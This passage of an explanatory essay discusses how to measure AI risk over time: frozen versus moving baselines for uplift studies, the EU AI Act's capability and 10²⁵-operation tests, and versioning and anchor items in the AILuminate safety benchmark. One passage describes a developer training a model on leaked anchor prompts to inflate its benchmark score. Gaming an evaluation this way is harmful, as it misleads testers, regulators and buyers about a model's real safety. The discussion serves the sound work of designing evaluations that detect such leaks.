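The main practical problem with a 2021 baseline is that it becomes harder to reconstruct over time. To measure it, researchers would give one group of volunteers the tools of 2021 and another group the new model. The first group could not see AI summaries in search results or papers published after 2021. Some websites from 2021 no longer exist, and volunteers may have learned useful methods from a chatbot before the study began. A 2023 baseline would also require that year's models, which developers may have withdrawn.

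These problems bias the result in different directions. Missing websites make the comparison group weaker than people were in 2021, which makes the new model look more dangerous. Volunteers who have already learned from chatbots make the group stronger, which makes the model look safer. Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by measuring the baseline now and keeping the tasks, scores and study details for later comparisons. But they will have no baseline scores for any harder tasks they need later.

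The background risk changes as well. Suppose an attempted biological attack had a 10% chance of success with the tools of 2021. Cheaper laboratory equipment raises this to 14%, and a new AI model then raises it to 16%. The frozen comparison shows an increase of 6 percentage points, but the model accounts for only 2 of them. If better vaccines had instead lowered the chance to 6% and the model had raised it back to 10%, the frozen comparison would show no increase, even though the model added 4 points.

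Researchers can separate these effects by giving the comparison group today's equipment, papers and defences, but no modern AI. This measures what AI adds under current conditions, and still prevents earlier AI releases from raising the baseline. But it is difficult to decide what to remove, because AI is now part of search engines and laboratory software.

The Frontier Model Forum also objects that a static standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it may be unsustainable without industry-wide rules. This objection is about who bears the burden of safety, not whether the frozen measurement is correct. A company could report the full increase since 2021 even if it decided to release the model.

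The forum suggests that developers could instead commit to standards as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information to make this possible. This would discourage any one company from falling behind the rest. But if all the companies loosened their safeguards together, the baseline would fall too, so the commitment would also need a frozen minimum.

### The two tests in the EU AI Act

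The EU AI Act uses a moving test and a fixed one to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models have extra duties, including testing them for such risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft.

Under the moving test in Article 51, a model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the fixed test, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers.

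The capability test compares a model with the leading models, so a model can fall out of the class without becoming less dangerous. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks when the best model completes 45%. If a new best model later completes 90%, the first model no longer comes close to matching the best, although it gives an attacker as much help as before.

The compute threshold keeps some of these models in the class. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the European Commission can reject the argument. As more companies train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the presumption of systemic risk covers more models far behind the leaders.

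The number becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only an eighth as many in two years:

10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

The presumption would no longer apply to a new model with the same abilities. The capability test would cover it only if it still matched the leading models. Otherwise, the Commission could designate the model based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

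The compute threshold is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, and it keeps large older models in the class. The capability test covers efficient new models that match the leading ones. An efficient model slightly behind those could meet neither test, even if it were more dangerous than every model that existed when the EU adopted the law in 2024.

The fixed test can also move, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks as technology changes. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶, so a developer can have duties under the EU presumption for a model that falls below California's threshold.

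### Versions, retests and anchor items

A benchmark can limit confusion by attaching a version, a test date and an expiry date to every grade. "Good" would become "Good, version 1.0, tested in March 2026, valid until March 2027". When the grade expired, the developer would have to test the product again with current prompts.

Under AILuminate's rules, as under those of v0.5, results from withdrawn versions are obsolete and altered systems count as untested. Ghosh and colleagues allow new results from an old version only for internal development, or in scientific publications that also report results from the newest version. Developers who break the rules can lose the right to use the benchmark's trademarks or be permanently banned.

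These rules don't connect the old scores with the new ones. The best way to connect them is to test some old models on the new prompts. Suppose D's violation rate was 2% on the old prompts and is 6% on the new ones, while a new model, F, has a rate of 3% on the new prompts. F's rate is half of D's on the same prompts, but F looks worse if a reader compares its 3% with D's old 2%.

If the new prompts also tripled F's violation rate, F would have scored about 1% on the old test. Testing several old models shows whether this assumption is reasonable. If the new prompts triple D's rate but leave A's unchanged, no single conversion factor will work. Open-weight models are useful for these retests because a tester can keep a copy, while a developer can withdraw or silently change a closed model. The tester should also save every old response so they can relabel it with a new judge without rerunning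 the model.

When nobody can run the old models, testers can use anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions of the test. School examiners use them to compare students who took different tests. A common rule is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of a test and cover the same topics as the full test, in the same proportions.

Suppose 2,000 prompts appear in both versions of the safety test. D violated the rules on 40 of them (2%), and F violated them on 20 (1%). F also violated the rules on 3% of the prompts that appear only in the new version, so those are about three times as hard for F as the shared prompts. The tester can place F at about 1% on the old scale without running D again.

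Chance limits the precision of this link. With 20 violations against 40, F's rate is half of D's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.86, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. If a benchmark connected five versions through four separate links of this precision, the factor would grow to about 2.9. If every version keeps some of the original anchors, the tester can compare the latest model directly with the first ones, and the error does not accumulate.

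Anchors are also useful to a developer who wants a better score. If F's developer trained it on leaked anchor prompts, F's rate on the anchors might fall from 1% to 0.5%, while its rate on the new prompts stayed at 3%. The tester would conclude that the new prompts were six times as hard as the anchors and place F at 0.5% on the old scale. The leak would double F's apparent improvement over D. Testers should keep anchors hidden and check them against fresh prompts of the same kind. If new models do much better on the anchors than on the fresh prompts, the anchors have probably leaked.

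A regulator might prefer a baseline that can tighten but never loosen:

new limit = the lower of the old limit and the current reference rate

This prevents risk from accumulating, but it also lets lucky results lower the limit. If ten successive reference models all have a true rate of 0.5% and each answers 1,000 prompts, the lowest observed rate will average about 0.19%, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse. Later developers would then have to meet a limit below the true rate of every reference model. The regulator could reduce this error by lowering the limit only when the improvement is larger than chance can explain.

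### Publishing three figures together

A benchmark doesn't have to choose between a moving and a frozen baseline. It can publish the violation rate, the ratio to a frozen reference and the ratio to the current one. Suppose a company releases a new model each year, and the tester runs every model on the same prompts:

| Year | Violation rate | Ratio to the 2026 reference (2%) | Current reference rate | Ratio to the current reference |
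|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 1.2% | 0.6 | 0.5% | 2.4 |

By 2028 the company has cut its model's violation rate by 40%, but that rate has gone from equal to the reference's to 2.4 times as high. On AILuminate's scale, the model's grade would fall from Good to Fair. Both ratios are accurate, so the company could advertise the frozen one and a competitor could advertise the current one.

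A buyer can use the current ratio to see whether safer products exist, and a researcher can use the frozen ratio to measure progress. A regulator who has set a limit on harm needs the violation rate, because neither ratio shows how often the model gives dangerous answers.
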